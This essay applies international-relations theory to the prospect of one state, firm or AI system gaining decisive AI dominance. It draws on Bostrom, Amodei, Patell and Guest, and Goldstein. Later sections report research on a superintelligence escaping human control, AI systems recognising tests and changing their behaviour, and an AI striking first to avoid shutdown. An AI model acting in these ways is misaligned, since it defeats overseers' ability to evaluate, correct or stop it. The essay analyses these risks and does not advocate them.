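Much of the argument that a dominant AI actor would keep the peace resembles hegemonic stability theory. An actor with most of the world's AI would have the most to lose from a disaster, so it might pay for global safety even if others contributed nothing, as Kindleberger's single stabilizer would. Enforcement would also be easier for it than for past hegemons, because it could shut down a dangerous project in any country.

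Unlike Organski's dominant power, an AI actor with a decisive advantage would not need other countries' consent to keep the peace. Organski's dominant power needs satisfied great powers on its side, because together they are too strong for a challenger. It keeps the peace partly by leaving them little to gain from a war. An actor with a decisive advantage can leave them almost no chance of winning one, however much they would gain from victory. War would then be unlikely even if every other country hated the order, and that actor would have much less reason to share the order's benefits.

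Gilpin's cycle of rising and declining hegemons might also stop. His hegemons decline partly because rivals copy what made them strong, and a dominant AI actor that stopped all other AI programmes would prevent this. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable. That would rule out another hegemonic war, but in Gilpin's theory such wars are also how international orders, including bad ones, get replaced.

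### Power without an outside check

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. A badly governed state today falls behind its competitors. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, though a good one might preserve different societies within itself as insurance.

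Even a democracy might not remain democratic after winning an AI race. Governments now need many people to carry out repression, and some of them refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit, so that a handful of people could command an army of drones. He wants democracies to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee autonomous weapons. Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic. They argue that any AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, and that a race would make this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret. A law passed before the race was won would help only if the people running the AI still had to obey it afterwards.

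Other countries would have to trust the winner without being able to check its power. An article in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei's plan would give this power to a United States that attacks and coerces other countries. The article is polemical, but American allies that have faced tariffs and demands since 2025 could also reasonably ask what would restrain the United States once it no longer needed them. Monteiro's work on unipolarity suggests that some weak states would resist even a far stronger power, so the winner might fight wars to enforce its peace.

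Amodei's reply to those who would prefer a balance is that several AI powers might deter each other while each represses its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. Balance-of-power theory has always had this limitation, because a balance preserves states without necessarily protecting the people who live in them. But a single dominant power could also repress its own citizens, and they would have no foreign rival to flee to.

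### Can the winner promise restraint?

A leader that wanted to reassure other states would have to persuade them before it was strong enough to ignore them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with the power to do so. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but think fear of one could still lead rivals to attack.

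One approach is to send costly signals, which are actions that a leader with aggressive plans would supposedly be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Voters may not mind, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
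| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive leader will pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive leader will pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | Keeping AI chips in a country that can seize them | The stake may be too small, or the leader may take it back by force |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. The aggressive leader will send the same signals, wait until it is dominant, and then do as it likes. The other two signals can work in Patell and Guest's model, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination.

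A large shift in power undermines this condition by raising the gain and shrinking the penalty. Amodei thinks AI might make economies grow by 10–20% a year. At 20%, an economy would be about six times as large after ten years, so a penalty that was once 3% of its annual output would be only about 0.5%.

A change in intentions is the other problem. The leader may be sincere today and have a different government in five years, or the same government may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if the leader dominated it, and *r* the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if

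*r* ≤ *c* / *V*

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 20% risk of domination before it prefers war. The worse domination looks to the rival, the less risk it will accept.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of attack. The United States might build AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to design them no matter who asked. It might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory.

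If they worked, such guarantees would be much better than promises, because a new president's intentions would not matter. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need intrusive inspections to prove that no secret, unrestricted system existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. The same two problems therefore remain, since greater power gives a leader more ways around a guarantee and a change in aims gives it a reason to look for them.

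Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen, because signals of restraint can then prevent a war without being fully convincing. Suppose a rival will tolerate a 20% risk of being dominated by the United States. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first. If the rival is certain that the United States would then dominate it, the risk is 25%, which is more than it will tolerate. If American signals lower that last probability from 100% to 60%, the risk falls to 15% and the rival has no reason to attack.

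This argument is persuasive for the period before any actor is dominant. Once one is, the first two doubts disappear and only the doubt about its intentions remains. Patell and Guest suggest that restraint may have to last only until others catch up, but others will never catch up if the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

### A dominant company

Private companies build the most advanced American AI, so the first dominant actor might be a firm. Patell and Guest think foreign governments would still treat its AI as part of American power. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers described the company's abilities as an extension of the state's.

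A firm acting on its own would have advanced AI but neither the legitimacy nor the infrastructure of a state. Amodei concedes that this is awkward for him to say, but he ranks AI companies as the next risk after China, the leading democracies and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He thinks a company could use its products to manipulate its millions of users, and that ordinary corporate governance is inadequate for controlling this much power. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build military hardware in private or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without supervision. But a firm strong enough to dominate governments could break such promises, just as a dominant state could break its own.

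An AI firm's home government could seize its data centres, so a firm is less likely than a state to stay dominant. But governments can be slow to act. The East India Company, a British trading firm, conquered much of India with its own army, and the Crown did not take over its territories until 1858.

A dominant firm might at least spend more on safety. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, and they add nearly 5% to the cost of answering users for some models. Amodei worries that competing companies will drop such filters to save money. A firm without competitors could keep them without losing customers, although it would also have less to fear from a bad safety record.

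### An AI system as the rising power

States and firms might lose control of the AI that made them dominant. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark attacks Amodei's 2024 proposal on these grounds, arguing that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top of the international hierarchy.

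A system far more capable than people would not need to bargain with them, so whether its peace was worth having would depend entirely on its goals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein studies the case where AI systems and people are closer to equal. He assumes the systems have roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with ours and the capacity to plan strategically. Even without a state, they might pool money online and organise strikes, or fight as rebels inside existing countries.

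Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, which leaves 0.2 to share if they make a deal. But if both sides are overconfident and put their own chances at 70%, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together they expect 1.12, which is more than the total of 1, so no deal will satisfy both.

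He thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI. Benchmark scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, and nobody has fought this kind of war before. The two sides may reason differently from the same evidence. People may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so never consider bargaining with them.

Commitment would be harder still, because people would doubt any deal that a much stronger AI could later break. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. Some disputes would be about power itself, since an off switch would weaken the AI and letting it improve itself would strengthen it. A compromise on either question would shift bargaining power in the next round, as control of the Golan Heights did in Fearon's example.

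Once war began, it could be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe tacit limits such as borders or the ban on poison gas, which work because each side has something similar to protect. AI systems might have no cities or civilians to protect. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same.

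To make war less likely, Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they grow. He would also give AI systems more to lose by letting them own property, trade with people, take part in democratic politics, or even hold a territory such as Antarctica. These remedies partly conflict. Property and territory would make peace more valuable to AI systems but would also make them more powerful. An AI that wanted to improve itself might see the cap as a reason to fight.

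The most direct reply to Goldstein is that war requires conflicting goals, and developers are trying to build AI that shares human goals. In Organski's terms, they want the rising power to be satisfied before it overtakes us. But researchers have difficulty recognising in advance whether a rising state will be satisfied, and this may be harder with AI, because Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They also warn that people might try to shut down an AI they feared, and that an AI expecting this might strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

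### A near tie in late 2026

As of December 2026, no state, company or AI system is close to this kind of dominance. Epoch AI reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Chinese developers are only months behind. No country can build frontier AI alone, either. Sebastian Mallaby points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that even the United States depends on Dutch circuit-printing machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

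The tie may not last. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. If AI also does the rest of the research, a small lead could grow quickly. Amodei fears such a runaway advantage and doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind. An AI power might find ways to disable those weapons, or might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving its government a clear moment to threaten retaliation. Fearon's objections to a disarming strike do not apply to a takeover of this kind, though nobody has shown that propaganda could accomplish one.

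Governments could use the remaining time to keep several AI powers in existence. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips with built-in limits that other countries could verify. One kind of guarantee would keep AI from significantly changing the balance of power among the major states. Another would let the balance shift but protect each state's sovereignty, especially its nuclear deterrent. The second looks easier to negotiate, because the leading state could keep its economic advantage. But the technology may take several years to develop, and neither guarantee would stop a government from using AI against its own people.
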